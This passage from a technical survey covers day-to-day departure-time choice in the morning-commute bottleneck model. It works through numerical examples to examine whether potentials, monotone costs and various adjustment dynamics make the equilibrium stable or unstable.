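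These effects are not symmetric, but a potential might still exist if we consider only moves between options, as with small players in general. We therefore need to check how one person's switch changes another's gain from switching. Suppose Dora is thinking of leaving at minute −55 instead of −75, and Eli at −45 instead of −65. All four times lead to an early arrival.

If Dora switches, everyone who leaves between −75 and −55 has one fewer car ahead and saves 0.5. Those who leave later save nothing, because Dora is still ahead of them. Eli's current time improves but the alternative does not, so Eli's gain from switching falls by 0.5. If Eli switches instead, everyone who leaves between −65 and −45 saves 0.5. That includes anyone who leaves at −55, so Dora's gain from switching rises by 0.5.

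An exact potential exists only if the two effects are equal, but here they have opposite signs. These costs therefore have no counterpart to Rosenthal's sum or Beckmann's integral, and the convergence proofs for potential games do not apply to the bottleneck model.

### An optimisation problem without a potential

The equilibrium nevertheless solves an optimisation problem. Suppose a planner could assign each commuter a time to cross the bridge and wanted to minimise the total cost of being early or late. Let x(a) be the number of cars per minute that cross at minute a, and c(a) the cost of arriving then. The planner's problem is to

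minimise the integral of c(a)·x(a), subject to 0 ≤ x(a) ≤ s and a total of N crossings.

This is a linear programme because the objective and the constraints are linear in x. The solution uses the 100 least costly minutes, from −80 to 20, at full capacity. The total cost of being early or late is then 2,000.

Each capacity limit has a multiplier u(a), which measures how much the total would fall if one more car could cross at minute a. If the bridge had room for an extra car at minute 0, a commuter from either end of the rush hour could take it and save 40. At minute −40 the saving would be 20. These savings equal the equilibrium waits of commuters who arrive at those times. The conditions for an optimum are that c(a) + u(a) is the same at every minute in use and no lower at any other, and that u(a) is positive only when the bridge is full. These are also the conditions for equilibrium if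 we read u(a) as the wait.

Iryo and Yoshii published this equivalence in 2007. Iryo's summary in *Departure Time Choices in Traffic Congestion* is that equilibrium minimises the travellers' total schedule cost and that the delays are the dual variables, another name for the multipliers. In *A new look at departure time choice equilibrium models with heterogeneous users*, Akamatsu, Wada and colleagues (2020) state the programme in continuous time and use it to find equilibria for commuters with different preferences. The programme determines only when cars leave the bridge and how long they wait. The analyst then subtracts each wait from the arrival time to get the departure time from home. This step again requires the cost of being early to fall by less than one per minute, which here means β < 1.

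Every small switch changes Beckmann's function by the switcher's own saving. The linear programme's objective lacks this property because it leaves out queueing time. Suppose all 100 commuters leave in quick succession at minute −80. The bridge still works at full capacity from −80 to 20, so the total schedule cost is 2,000, its minimum, and the objective has the same value as at equilibrium. But the last driver waits 100 minutes and still arrives 20 minutes late, at a cost of 140.

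The objective can even rise when someone makes a better response. If the last driver left at minute 21 instead, they would cross without waiting and their cost would fall by 98 to 42, but the total schedule cost would rise by 2. The objective is therefore not a Lyapunov function for commuters who revise their departure times. Another function might still work for a particular adjustment rule. *On the global stability of departure time user equilibrium* (2018) takes a Lyapunov approach to a different process, in which people revise their arrival times and scheduling payoffs.

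### Monotone delays, but not monotone costs

Costs can be monotone without having a potential, as in the example of the three crossing streets. As before, costs are monotone if (y − x)·(C(y) − C(x)) is at least 0 for any two states x and y. This means that when people switch options, the option they join must become worse by at least as much as the one they leave.

For waiting times alone, a queue only just meets this condition. Suppose two commuters who used to leave around minute 0 now leave around minute −60. Everyone who leaves in between has two more cars ahead and waits two more minutes. Around minute −60, some people leave before the two commuters and some after, so the average wait rises by one minute. It also rises by one minute around minute 0. Both departure times have become worse by the same amount, so the expression is 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.

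The same holds for any rearrangement of departures within a lasting queue. Let Z(t) be how many more people have left by minute t under the new pattern than under the old one. The wait changes by Z(t)/s, and the departure rate changes by the derivative Z′(t). The expression is therefore the integral of Z·Z′/s, which equals the change in Z²/(2s) from the beginning of the queue to the end. That difference is zero because, under both patterns, nobody has left before the rush hour and everybody has left by the end of it.

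Richard Mounce proved a more general theorem in 2006. As Lamotte and Geroliminis (2018) state it in *A quantitative analysis of (in)stability in the morning commute problem*, the delay at a bottleneck is a monotone function of the flow into it if and only if the capacity never falls over time. If a lane closed halfway through the rush hour, each extra car would cause longer delays after the closure than before it. People who switched from late to early departures would then add more delay at their old departure time than at their new one.

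Commuters care about more than waiting time, which is enough to make the expression negative. An extra minute in the queue adds 0.5 to a commuter's cost around minute −60, where people arrive early, and 3 around minute 0, where they arrive late. The two switchers raised the average cost of the option they joined by 0.5 and that of the option they left by 3, so the expression is 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 3 = −5.

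To obtain the general formula, we split the integral of Z·Z′ at the on-time departure, which is at minute −40 here. Let Z now stand for the number of extra people who have left by then. The first part of the integral contributes (1 − β)Z²/(2s). In the second part Z returns to zero, which contributes −(1 + γ)Z²/(2s). Together they give

−(β + γ)Z²/(2s).

With Z = 2 this is −2.5 × 4/2 = −5. The formula is a linear approximation because it ignores changes in who arrives early and who arrives late, but it is exact for the two switchers, who leave well away from minute −40. The expression is negative, which causes the problem, only if a rearrangement changes the number of people who leave before the on-time departure. If people switch between two departure times that both lead to an early arrival, Z is zero at minute −40 and so is the expression.

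Suppose the switch was a mistake. The two commuters' average cost has risen to 40.5, but leaving around minute 0 now has a cost of about 43. If two commuters instead switch by mistake from minute −60 to minute 0, their cost falls to 37, while the cost of their old departure time falls only to 39.5. In both cases, given the new costs, the commuters have no reason to switch back.

### The value of time at the destination

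Lamotte and Geroliminis express the condition in terms of how much people value their time in different places. As Bar-Gera and colleagues explain, Vickrey derived β and γ from the value of a minute at home and of a minute at work before and after the preferred arrival time. In this example, a minute at home is worth 1 and a minute in the queue is worth nothing. A minute at work is worth 1 − β = 0.5 before minute 0 and 1 + γ = 3 afterwards. Each minute early costs 0.5 because the commuter could have spent it at home, and each minute late costs 2 because the commuter spends it at home, where it is worth 1, instead of at work, where it would be worth 3.

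In their 2018 abstract, Lamotte and Geroliminis extend Mounce's theorem to departure times. They measure time by its value at work, so that every unit of delay costs the same. The bridge's capacity must then be in cars per unit of value. The bridge always lets through one car per minute. Before minute 0, each minute is worth 0.5, so the capacity is 2. Afterwards, each minute is worth 3, so the capacity is 1/3. In these units, the bridge loses five-sixths of its capacity at minute 0, when everyone wants to arrive, so Mounce's theorem rules out monotone costs.

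In general, the new capacity is s divided by the value of a minute at work, so it never falls if that value never rises. *Monotonicity in the trip scheduling problem* (Lamotte and Geroliminis, 2021) states the full result, that the costs are monotone if and only if the marginal utility of time at the destination (the value of one more minute there) never increases over the period.

The theorem also shows that monotonicity fails even without the sharp change at minute 0. If the value of a minute at work rose gradually from 0.5 to 3 over an hour, the expression would be minus the integral of its rate of increase times Z²/(2s), which is still negative. Flexible working hours could make the increase smaller, but the costs would be monotone only if the increase disappeared. A survey by Yin-Yen Tseng and Erik Verhoef, which Lamotte and Geroliminis cite, supports the assumption that the value of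 time at work rises during the morning.

Iryo had already suggested in a talk that monotonicity may fail when travellers face a schedule constraint, especially if they try to arrive on time. According to Jin, Iryo argued in 2008 that the instability arises because the scheduling cost first falls and then rises, and so is not monotone in time. The later theorem gives a more precise condition. If being early carried no penalty, the scheduling cost would never fall, but the value of a minute at work would still rise from 1 to 3 at minute 0, and the costs would still not be monotone.

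### Why the evening is different

In the evening, many people care when they leave work, for example because a shift ends at five, but they may value a minute at home the same whenever they get there. An extra minute in the queue then costs everyone 1. If two people switch from a late to an early departure within a lasting queue, the average cost of both times rises by 1, so the expression is zero instead of −5. The costs are monotone, and Lamotte and Geroliminis conclude that the evening commute is stable in continuous time under various adjustment rules.

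The evening queue has no potential either. If Dora and Eli were leaving work, one would still raise the other's gain from switching while the other lowered it, now by one minute each. So one-way delays are not enough to prevent convergence. The difference between morning and evening comes from how the cost of a delay changes over time.

The time of day matters only because of these preferences. If a parent has to reach a nursery before it closes, time at the destination becomes more valuable at the deadline, so the trip falls under the same case of the theorem as a morning commute. A morning trip has monotone costs if an extra minute at the destination is never worth more later than earlier.

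The result also depends on the assumption that all delay occurs at a single point. Lamotte and Geroliminis consider a region in which speed depends on how many cars are on its streets. A trip's duration then depends on the traffic throughout the trip, so someone who leaves later can slow down people who are already driving. They show that when congestion is light, a simpler, monotone function approximates the costs well. This result and their numerical tests suggest that, in light traffic, the population would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance under many revision protocols, but that heavy congestion may make the equilibrium unstable. They think the network's spatial layout is perhaps the most important factor in stability.

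### A model with three time slots

Iryo and Watling (2019), in *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users*, study stability in a much smaller model, with two groups of travellers and two options for each group. They classify such models into nine cases, based on whether travellers who choose an option make it more or less attractive to their own group and to the other group, and which of these effects are stronger. Their results hold for any smooth enough revision protocol under which travellers switch only to better options. Ordinary route choice is Case 2, in which a stable equilibrium always exists.

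The departure-time model divides the morning rush hour into three slots. Group A chooses between slots 1 and 2, and group B between slots 2 and 3. Each traveller adds one unit of delay to their own slot and k units to every later slot, where k is greater than 1.

When people in group B switch from slot 3 to slot 2, they make slot 2 worse, which encourages group A to go earlier, in slot 1. When people in group A switch from slot 2 to slot 1, they also make slot 2 worse, by a net k − 1, but they do not affect slot 3, because they are ahead of it either way. Their switch therefore encourages group B to go later, in slot 3.

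The outcome also depends on how group A's choices affect its own members. If more of them use slot 1, that slot becomes worse by 1 and slot 2 becomes worse by k − 1. If k is greater than 2, slot 1 therefore becomes relatively more attractive as more of them choose it. This is Case 8, in which an equilibrium where both groups use both of their options is always unstable. If k is less than 2, the model is in Case 9, in which such an equilibrium is stable, although a game in this case can also contain a cycle.

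Iryo and Watling simulate an example with k = 2.5 in which each group splits evenly between its two slots at equilibrium. Under the Smith dynamic, a population that starts with shares of 0.49999 instead of 0.5 moves away from the equilibrium and settles into a cycle. A population that starts with 90 per cent of each group in its earlier slot also ends up in a cycle.

The threshold at k = 2 is also where these costs stop being monotone. If the shares that choose the earlier slot change by z_A and z_B, the expression in the definition is

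(2 − k)·(z_A² − z_A·z_B + z_B²),

and the second factor is positive whenever anything changes. In a lasting queue, an extra car delays every car in later slots but, on average, only half of the cars in its own, which corresponds to k = 2. Waiting times alone are therefore exactly at the threshold, as they were in the continuous model. The higher cost of delay for people who arrive late then makes the morning commute non-monotone.

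### Which assumption is responsible

The bottleneck model differs from finite congestion games in that it has small players, a continuous choice of departure time and a different cost structure. Any of these differences could in principle explain why the convergence theorems do not apply.

The game still has no potential when individual drivers replace the small players. Satsukawa and colleagues consider 101 cars with the same capacity, β and γ as above, and find a pattern in which the first car leaves at minute −80 and every driver has a cost of 40. This pattern is not an exact equilibrium, because the drivers who arrive late cross the bridge one minute apart but leave home three minutes apart. The driver who leaves at minute −10 could wait until just before the next one leaves at −7, keep the same place in the queue and save almost three minutes.

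These games may therefore have no equilibrium in fixed choices, whereas a finite game with a potential always has one. Satsukawa and colleagues instead use an approximate equilibrium, in which no driver can save more than (1 + γ)/s = 3 minutes by switching departure time. This margin shrinks to zero as the cars become smaller. Their proof that the game is weakly acyclic also assumes that drivers estimate the cost of another departure time from the costs other drivers experienced that day. They could not prove weak acyclicity for drivers who correctly foresee the effect of their own switch.

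Continuous departure times make the proofs harder but do not by themselves prevent convergence. The train passengers could board at any moment, and their boarding pattern still converged. Conversely, the model with three time slots cycles even though each traveller has only two options.

The remaining explanation is the cost structure. The bottleneck model has no potential function because each traveler delays only those who depart later. Its costs are also not monotone, since time at work becomes more valuable during the morning. The comparison with the evening suggests that the lack of monotonicity matters more for convergence. Smaller daily steps do not avoid this problem, since −(β + γ)Z²/(2s) is negative for a shift of any size.

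None of this proves that the morning equilibrium is unstable. Either a potential or monotone costs is enough for convergence under suitable dynamics, but neither is necessary. In the journal abstract, Lamotte and Geroliminis write that their result "suggests (but does not prove)" that the morning equilibrium is likely to be unstable under many other preferences and adjustment rules.

Iryo and Watling's Case 9 includes games that have neither a potential nor monotone costs but still have a stable equilibrium. Suppose two groups, A and B, each choose between two options, and a shift of a given size by either group towards one of its options makes that option one unit less attractive to that group. The same shift by A towards its first option also makes B's first option one unit less attractive, while the same shift by B makes A's first option ten units more attractive. The effects between the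 groups are unequal, so there is no potential. If both groups shift towards their first options together, the benefit to A outweighs the other effects, so the costs are not monotone. Yet if both groups use both options at equilibrium, the population returns to it after a small disturbance, because each group's effect on itself is stabilising. Proving that commuters would fail to return therefore requires following the switches that a given adjustment rule produces.

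## Proofs that departure-time equilibria are unstable

Lamotte and Geroliminis cite four works from 2000 to 2018 that found the morning equilibrium to be unstable under particular adjustment rules. Only the last contains a general proof, and the others rely largely on computation. Further proofs followed in 2019 and 2026, for different rules and with different meanings of "unstable".

### Smith's dynamic

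In *An analysis of instability in a departure time choice problem* (2008), Takamasa Iryo studies the bottleneck model under a rule, based on the work of Smith and Mounce, in which travellers gradually move towards departure times with lower costs. Iryo defines a function that measures how far the departure pattern is from equilibrium, and uses approximations to work out how this function changes from day to day. Iryo concludes that the system does not converge in some cases, and attributes this to the non-monotone schedule cost.

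Smith's own function V, which is built from the squares of the savings still available, shows how such a measure can rise. People who switch have less left to gain, which lowers V, but their moves also change the costs. With monotone costs, this second effect never raises V. For switches within a lasting morning queue, however, its contribution to the rate of change of V is

+(β + γ)z²/(2s),

where z is the net rate at which people switch from departures after the on-time one to departures before it. In the example with 100 commuters, β = 0.5, γ = 2 and s = 1, this is 1.25z².

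Close to equilibrium, the second effect outweighs the first, so V rises unless the moves across the on-time departure almost cancel out. If all cost differences are half as large, people switch half as fast, and the second effect shrinks to a quarter. The first shrinks to an eighth, because it multiplies the switching rate by a squared saving.

This calculation does not prove that commuters never settle, because V might rise for a while and fall later, and the formula leaves out people who move to times outside the queue. Iryo supplemented the approximations with a numerical test. In *Stabilisation strategy for unstable transport systems under general evolutionary dynamics*, Iryo, Smith and Watling (2020) say the 2008 result was shown "numerically" and use "mathematically" only for a 2019 result.

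These models treat the day as a continuous number. Iryo and colleagues explain this by supposing that each traveller reconsiders with probability φ every day, and then letting φ shrink to zero. If φ is 0.01, one unit of time in the equation corresponds to a hundred days. Because so few travellers reconsider on any one day, instability in such an equation cannot be due merely to too many people switching at once, which caused the swings between two roads.

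### Two equations without a theorem

*Variational Analysis of Nash Equilibria for a Model of Traffic Flow* (Bressan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) proposes two equations for how departure times change from day to day, using a more detailed model of the road. Cars slow down as density rises, and a queue forms at the entrance when more cars arrive than the highway can admit. A driver's cost falls with a later departure and rises with a later arrival.

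Let u(x) be the rate of departures at time x and Φ(x) the cost of leaving then. In the first equation, drivers shift their departure times little by little in the direction that lowers their cost, and they shift faster where the cost is steeper:

rate of change of u = d/dx (u·dΦ/dx).

The second equation is the Smith dynamic with a continuous range of departure times, so drivers can jump from any time to any other.

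Bressan and colleagues proved that the equilibrium minimises the highest cost that any driver incurs. This is not enough to make the highest cost a Lyapunov function for the equilibrium, because other departure patterns achieve the same minimum. For example, drivers who wait at the entrance could instead leave home at the moment they would have got onto the highway. They would arrive at the same time, and nobody's cost would rise. The paper also does not show that the highest cost falls under either equation.

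Bressan and colleagues' evidence about stability comes from two simulations, both starting from the departure pattern that minimises the drivers' total cost. The departure rate moved somewhat closer to the equilibrium but showed no sign of converging. They suspected that the system approaches a chaotic attractor, a set of states among which it wanders without settling into a regular cycle. When they simulated the first equation, they also smoothed the cost curve, which tends to make the system more stable. They wrote that even the linearised stability of their equations "remains an open problem". Jin later cited the paper as demonstrating instability, which is more than Bressan and colleagues claimed.

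Proofs are difficult partly because the delay from leaving at 7:40 depends on everyone who left before, so the equations link each departure time to many others. The standard test for stability, which replaces the equations near the equilibrium with linear ones and checks whether their solutions grow or shrink, often fails too. Iryo and Watling point out that most evolutionary dynamics have a kink at the equilibrium, because people move only from worse options to better ones.

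Suppose, for example, that at equilibrium one road carries three units of traffic and another carries one. Under Smith's rule, a small cost difference moves three times as much traffic when the busier road has the higher cost as when the quieter road does, so no single linear equation covers both cases. The replicator equation does not have this kink, although the bottleneck's costs also have kinks, for instance where arrivals change from early to late.

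### Five dynamics and a threshold

Guo, Yang and Huang (2018), in *Are We Really Solving the Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Problem*, proved that day-to-day changes in the departure rate cannot bring it to equilibrium in the standard bottleneck model if there are enough commuters. Their main proof concerns the proportional swap system, which is transport researchers' name for Smith's rule. They then extended it to the projected dynamical system, evolutionary traffic dynamics, simplex gravity flow dynamics and the network tâtonnement process. In these models, as in Smith's rule, commuters favour departure times with lower costs, but each model has a different formula for how many commuters move.

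According to Bar-Gera and colleagues, the proofs cover continuous days. For separate days, Guo and co-authors give numerical examples.

The same equations serve as algorithms for computing an equilibrium. An analyst often starts from a guess and lets simulated travellers adjust until they stop changing their choices. Guo and colleagues warn that such an algorithm may fail to find the equilibrium once travellers can choose when to leave. The question in their title refers to this problem.

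Satsukawa and colleagues describe the condition on the number of commuters as a threshold above which the process does not converge. It is not obvious why there should be a threshold, because the number of commuters only sets the scale in the bottleneck model. If 200 people have to cross the bridge instead of 100, the rush hour lasts twice as long, and every wait and every travel cost doubles. Under Smith's dynamic, the departure pattern then goes through the same changes, but four times as fast and spread over a period of the day twice as long. So if the equilibrium is unstable for 200 commuters, it is also unstable for 100.

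A threshold can therefore arise for Smith's rule only if something else in the set-up has a fixed length. This could be the period in which people may leave home, or the slots into which the analyst divides it.

### The replicator dynamic

In *Instability of departure time choice problem*, Iryo (2019) proved that the equilibrium of the bottleneck model is not Lyapunov stable under the replicator dynamic, so even arbitrarily small disturbances can grow beyond a fixed size. This equilibrium is the only one, so Iryo concluded that the model has no stable equilibrium under this dynamic.

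Relative entropy, the measure of distance from equilibrium that suits this dynamic, helps to explain why the morning commute is a problem for it. It changes at the rate (x* − x)·C(x). At equilibrium, every departure time from minute −80 to minute 20 has a cost of 40. As long as everyone leaves within that period, subtracting these equal costs makes no difference, so the rate is also

−(x − x*)·(C(x) − C(x*)).

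This is the negative of the expression in the definition of monotone costs, so relative entropy could not rise if the costs were monotone. In a lasting morning queue, however, it cannot fall, and for a small disturbance it rises at a rate of about (β + γ)Z²/(2s), or 1.25Z² in the example, where Z is the number of extra people who leave before minute −40.

Commuters who only copy one another never start using a departure time outside the period. The queue lasts the whole period as long as departure rates are close to their equilibrium values. For the population to return to equilibrium, the relative entropy would have to fall to zero, but it never falls close to equilibrium.

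This argument rules out a return to equilibrium, whereas Iryo's theorem shows that some small disturbances become large. Neither property implies the other. The ball on the circular track moves far from equilibrium before returning to it, and the replicator population on the three crossing streets with a = 2 never returns even though it stays close. The results on departure times therefore concern different properties, and some are proved more completely than others.

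| Work | Adjustment rule | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An analysis of instability in a departure time choice problem* | A rule based on Smith's | In some cases the system does not converge | Approximation and a numerical test |
| Bressan and colleagues | Gradual shifts, and Smith's rule | The equilibrium may be unstable | Simulation |
| Guo and colleagues | Smith's rule and four others | With enough commuters, the process does not reach equilibrium | Proof |
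| Iryo | Replicator | Some small disturbances become large | Proof |
| Bar-Gera and colleagues | Any rule that keeps the order of departure and follows the local slope of cost | No disturbance dies out | Proof |

### Commuters with different preferences

In the standard model, all commuters are alike, and at equilibrium each is indifferent among all departure times in the rush hour, so after a disturbance nobody has a particular time to go back to. Bar-Gera and colleagues thought this might cause the instability. If every commuter had one strictly best time, and the order of departures were known in advance, the equilibrium should be easier to restore.

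In their model, commuters differ in β and γ, and each has a number n between 0 and N. As n rises, β(n) rises and γ(n) falls, so the more a commuter minds being early, the less they mind being late. This would happen if commuters differed mainly in how much they value a minute at home, perhaps because some can work remotely. Someone who values time at home more loses more by arriving at work early and less by arriving late. As in the standard model, β has to stay below 1.

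Their main example has 600 commuters and a bottleneck that lets through 300 cars per hour, or one every 12 seconds. β runs from 0.01 to 0.91 and γ from 3 down to 1.2. At equilibrium, the rush hour begins about 95 minutes before the desired arrival time and ends about 25 minutes after it. Commuters arrive in the order of their numbers, and the longest wait is about 35 minutes.

Before the desired time, arriving a minute later lengthens the wait by exactly the β of the person who arrives then. Commuter 174, for instance, has a β of 0.271 and arrives an hour early. Before that point, the wait grows by less than 0.271 per minute, so this commuter would gain by arriving later. After it, the wait grows by more, so the commuter would gain by arriving earlier. Arriving 20 minutes before or after the best time would be as bad for the commuter as 1.5 extra minutes of waiting, and arriving exactly on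 time would be as bad as 13.5 extra minutes. With identical commuters, neither change would leave the commuter better or worse off.

Bar-Gera and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium. Between an earlier and a later arrival, a commuter with a higher number always has more reason to prefer the later one than a commuter with a lower number does, so at equilibrium people must arrive in the order of their numbers. The first and last commuters must also have no wait, which then determines when the rush hour starts.

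### Rules that keep the order

Bar-Gera and colleagues consider every adjustment rule that meets a few conditions, rather than testing particular rules. Commuters are short-sighted and choose tomorrow's departure time as if today's queue would form again. They respond to local pressure, looking only at how their own cost changes around the time they arrived. If arriving slightly earlier or later would have lowered that cost, they either shift their departure in that direction or keep it unchanged. The order of departures does not change from day to day.

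To follow such a rule, commuters mainly need to notice whether congestion was getting better or worse as they arrived. They may react strongly or weakly, and their reactions may differ from person to person. Jin had objected that earlier papers examined only a finite number of rules, but this class contains infinitely many.

Bar-Gera and colleagues expected these restrictions to help. When commuters respond only to local pressure, a disturbance in one part of the rush hour does not make those in other parts move. Commuters who keep their order are already in the order that equilibrium requires. The disturbances are also mild, because the queue still starts and ends at its equilibrium times.

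But the restrictions also fix everyone's arrival time. The bottleneck works at full capacity throughout the rush hour, so the person who is 150th in the order crosses at the same time every day. A commuter who leaves a minute earlier arrives no earlier and waits a minute longer.

Suppose a disturbance has made the queue too long for people who arrive between 70 and 50 minutes early. The excess wait rises steadily from zero at minute −70 to 3 minutes at minute −60, then falls back to zero at minute −50. The table follows three commuters under one rule in the class.

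| Arrives at minute | Excess wait today | Cheaper to arrive | Change in departure | Excess wait tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −65 | 1.5 | earlier | 1 minute earlier | 2.5 |
| −60 | 3 | earlier or later | none | 3 |
| −55 | 1.5 | later | 1 minute later | 0.5 |

A commuter who arrives at minute −65 faces an excess that grows by 0.3 minutes for each minute later they arrive, so they expect to save by arriving earlier. Their neighbours all leave earlier too, so everyone arrives at the usual time after a longer wait. People who arrive after minute −60 leave later and have a shorter wait. The excess therefore shifts towards earlier arrivals, and its peak stays at 3 minutes.

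The general proof uses the same steps. At equilibrium, each commuter's cost is flat at their own arrival time, so when the queue differs from equilibrium, the slope of their cost at that time is the slope of the deviation from the equilibrium wait. Let m be the largest deviation, and t* the first arrival time at which it occurs.

If the deviation at t* is an excess, it is smaller at every earlier time, so it must be rising at moments arbitrarily close to t*. Commuters who arrive at those moments have an incentive to arrive earlier. They leave at the same time as before or earlier but still arrive when they did before, so they wait at least as long. Because waiting times change continuously from one commuter to the next, the person who arrives at t* also waits at least as long as before. Tomorrow's largest deviation is therefore at least m.

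If the queue at t* is instead too short, costs are falling just before t*. Commuters who depart then either leave later or keep their departure time, so the shortfall at t* does not shrink.

The largest deviation therefore never shrinks, however small it was initially. No rule in the class returns a disturbed queue to equilibrium, even one designed for that disturbance.

### How much the theorem covers

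The proof shows that deviations from equilibrium do not shrink, but not that they grow. A rule under which nobody ever changes their departure time meets all the conditions and leaves every deviation as it is. Under this rule the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, although Bar-Gera and colleagues' definition counts it as unstable because disturbances do not die out. Deviations can grow under other rules in the class. In the example, people who arrive at minute −61 have an excess wait of 2.7 minutes. If they left half a minute earlier, the largest excess would rise to 3.2 minutes. In their closing remarks, Bar-Gera and colleagues write that commuters who react to local pressure move further from equilibrium, but their lemma proves only that these commuters get no closer.

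The theorem measures distance by the largest deviation from the equilibrium wait at any arrival time, but the average deviation cannot vanish either. The average could vanish alone if a spike in the deviation kept its height while becoming narrower and narrower, but a queue does not allow this. People arrive in the order in which they left, so the wait can rise by at most one minute per minute of arrival time. If the largest excess is 3 minutes and occurs among early arrivals, everyone who arrives in the preceding minute and a half has an excess of at least 1.5 minutes. Similar limits apply to late arrivals and to shortfalls.

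A more serious limitation is the assumption that commuters keep their order. Bar-Gera and colleagues expect that if orderly adjustment fails, less orderly adjustment will fail too. This is plausible but unproved, and the lemma gives some reason for doubt. In the lemma, commuters gain nothing by leaving earlier because all their neighbours do the same. If only a few people revised at a time and could overtake others, they would arrive earlier, as they intended. Satsukawa and colleagues' proof that their departure-time game is weakly acyclic relies on drivers switching one at a time in a suitable order.

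The lemma also does not depend on the jump in the value of time at minute 0, which makes morning costs non-monotone. The disturbance in the example affects only early arrivals, and the same steps would work for people who leave work early in the evening. Evening costs are monotone, and Lamotte and Geroliminis conclude that various adjustment rules are stable there. *Scheduling trips through a bottleneck* attributes previously reported failures to converge in the morning commute to non-monotone costs. Those costs cannot fully explain the failure in this example, which comes at least partly from the requirement that commuters keep their order.

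Bar-Gera and colleagues treat the standard model as the limiting case in which β(n) and γ(n) hardly vary, so the theorem covers populations as close to identical as one likes. If commuters are exactly identical, the analyst can relabel them every day so that they appear to keep their order. The lemma then applies if the relabelled changes still follow local pressure. Under many plausible rules they do not, and those rules need a separate analysis. Jin's later rule is presumably one of them. Under it, identical commuters move only between neighbouring departure times and do return to equilibrium after some disturbances.

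The argument also holds for continuous days. Suppose the wait at each arrival time changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the cost for the person who arrives then. This slope is zero at the peak of a deviation, so the peak does not shrink. If everyone reacts equally strongly, the deviation keeps its height and drifts towards earlier arrival times. Under Smith's rule, by contrast, commuters compare their departure time with all others. Bar-Gera and colleagues note that local adjustment does converge to equilibrium in many other queueing games, which makes its failure to converge here more surprising.

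The theorem is harder to extend to populations in which β and γ vary independently. Bar-Gera and colleagues take a first step by changing preferences in ways that do not affect the equilibrium. If someone who arrives early starts to mind lateness more, their best arrival time stays the same because they are not late. The analyst can therefore raise γ for early arrivals and β for late ones without changing the queue, even though β and γ no longer move in opposite directions.

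Some people in such a population may be almost indifferent between an early and a late arrival, and a small disturbance could make them switch. Bar-Gera and colleagues think the instability result is likely to hold if there are few such people. For a general mix of preferences, they leave open whether an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether commuters would return to it.

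## Adjustment rules built to reach the departure-time equilibrium

The theorem of Bar-Gera and colleagues rules out recovery when commuters keep their order and respond only to local pressure. Outside that class, researchers have constructed several rules under which commuters reach the morning equilibrium. Some rules give commuters more information, and others limit where they may move. Other researchers have changed the costs with tolls. How useful these results are depends on whether real commuters could know and do what each rule requires.

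In the earlier example, 100 commuters with β = 0.5 and γ = 2 cross a bridge that lets through one car per minute. At equilibrium they leave between minute −80 and minute 20, and everyone's cost is 40.

### Choosing the arrival time first

In Jin's 2020 model, commuters first choose when to arrive and then work out when to leave.

A commuter looks for an arrival minute when the bridge has spare capacity and the schedule cost is lower than at their current arrival time. There is no queue at such a minute, so their total cost would be the schedule cost alone. That is less than their current schedule cost, so the move lowers their total cost however short their present wait is.

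These moves can jump across the rush hour. A commuter who arrives at minute 15, with a schedule cost of 30, might switch to minute −50, where the cost is 25. Jin removes the jumps by ordering arrival times by schedule cost instead of clock time. Minutes −40 and 10 then have the same position, because both have a schedule cost of 20. One unit of schedule cost covers two minutes of early arrivals and half a minute of late ones, which is enough time for 2.5 cars to arrive.

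Jin calls the negative of the schedule cost the scheduling payoff, p, and treats the commuters as a fluid that flows towards p = 0. Let k be the number of cars per unit of payoff and κ its maximum, here 2.5. From one day r to the next, k follows an equation that traffic engineers normally use for cars on a road:

∂k/∂r + ∂q(k)/∂p = 0, where q(k) is the smaller of u·k and w·(κ − k).

The positive constants u and w set the speed of adjustment. The flow q is small when there are few commuters to move or little room left, so commuters cannot all crowd into the same attractive minute. The fluid comes to rest when it fills the payoffs from −40 to 0, since 40 × 2.5 = 100. These payoffs correspond to arrivals between minute −80 and minute 20.

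The total schedule cost helps to explain why the fluid settles. Everyone who moves gains payoff, so this cost falls at a rate equal to the integral of q over all payoffs. The rate is zero only when every payoff level is either full or empty, and a full stretch with free space ahead of it immediately starts to spread. In the 2018 preprint, Jin analysed only a small disturbance in a two-cell version. The published paper proves global stability, using the objective function of an optimisation problem as the Lyapunov function.

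Each day, Jin's model takes the longest stretch around minute 0 in which the bridge is full and assigns it equilibrium departure rates, 2 cars per minute for early arrivals and 1/3 for late ones. Everyone who arrives in that stretch then has the same cost. Because this formula determines the queue, commuters never accept a worse arrival time to avoid a long queue, a trade that can raise the total schedule cost. The model therefore assumes that commuters can already build the right queue, and the adjustment process only has to fill the right arrival times.

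Jin also assumes that commuters have complete information about the day's flows and costs, and that those with the same schedule cost spread themselves equally over the early and late arrival minutes with that cost. For example, if everyone left at minute 0, the last commuter would arrive 100 minutes late, at a schedule cost of 200. Arriving 400 minutes early has the same schedule cost, so equal spreading would make 80 of the 100 commuters early, some by more than six hours. Satsukawa and colleagues regard this kind of model as a different problem from the usual one, because commuters choose both their arrival and departure times.

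### Moving only to neighbouring times

Jin (2021), in *Stable local dynamics for day-to-day departure time choice*, drops the assumptions that drivers have complete information and choose their arrival times. Drivers compare their departure time only with the intervals just before and after it, and some of them move if a neighbouring interval has a lower cost. Jin proves that the user equilibrium is locally stable when the coefficients for moving earlier and later are symmetrical. According to Satsukawa and colleagues, this result requires that everyone already leaves within the equilibrium rush hour and that every part of that period is in use.

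A simplified rule of this kind shows how the equilibrium can be stable. It divides the rush hour into one-minute slots and sets the cost of each slot equal to the cost of the last driver to leave in it. The net number of drivers moving between neighbouring slots is proportional to the difference in cost. Let E_i be how many more drivers have left by the end of slot i than at equilibrium. Each extra driver raises the cost of slot i by 0.5 if the slot's drivers arrive early and by 3 if they arrive late.

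Only moves between slot i and slot i + 1 can change E_i. Among early arrivals, E_i changes at a rate proportional to E_(i+1) − E_i, so it always moves towards the value in the next slot. In the last slot E is zero, because everyone has left by then. The slot before it therefore returns to equilibrium, then the one before that, and so on back to minute −80. The drop from 3 to 0.5 at the on-time departure can temporarily make a disturbance up to six times larger as the disturbance passes from late arrivals to early ones, but it does not prevent the return to equilibrium.

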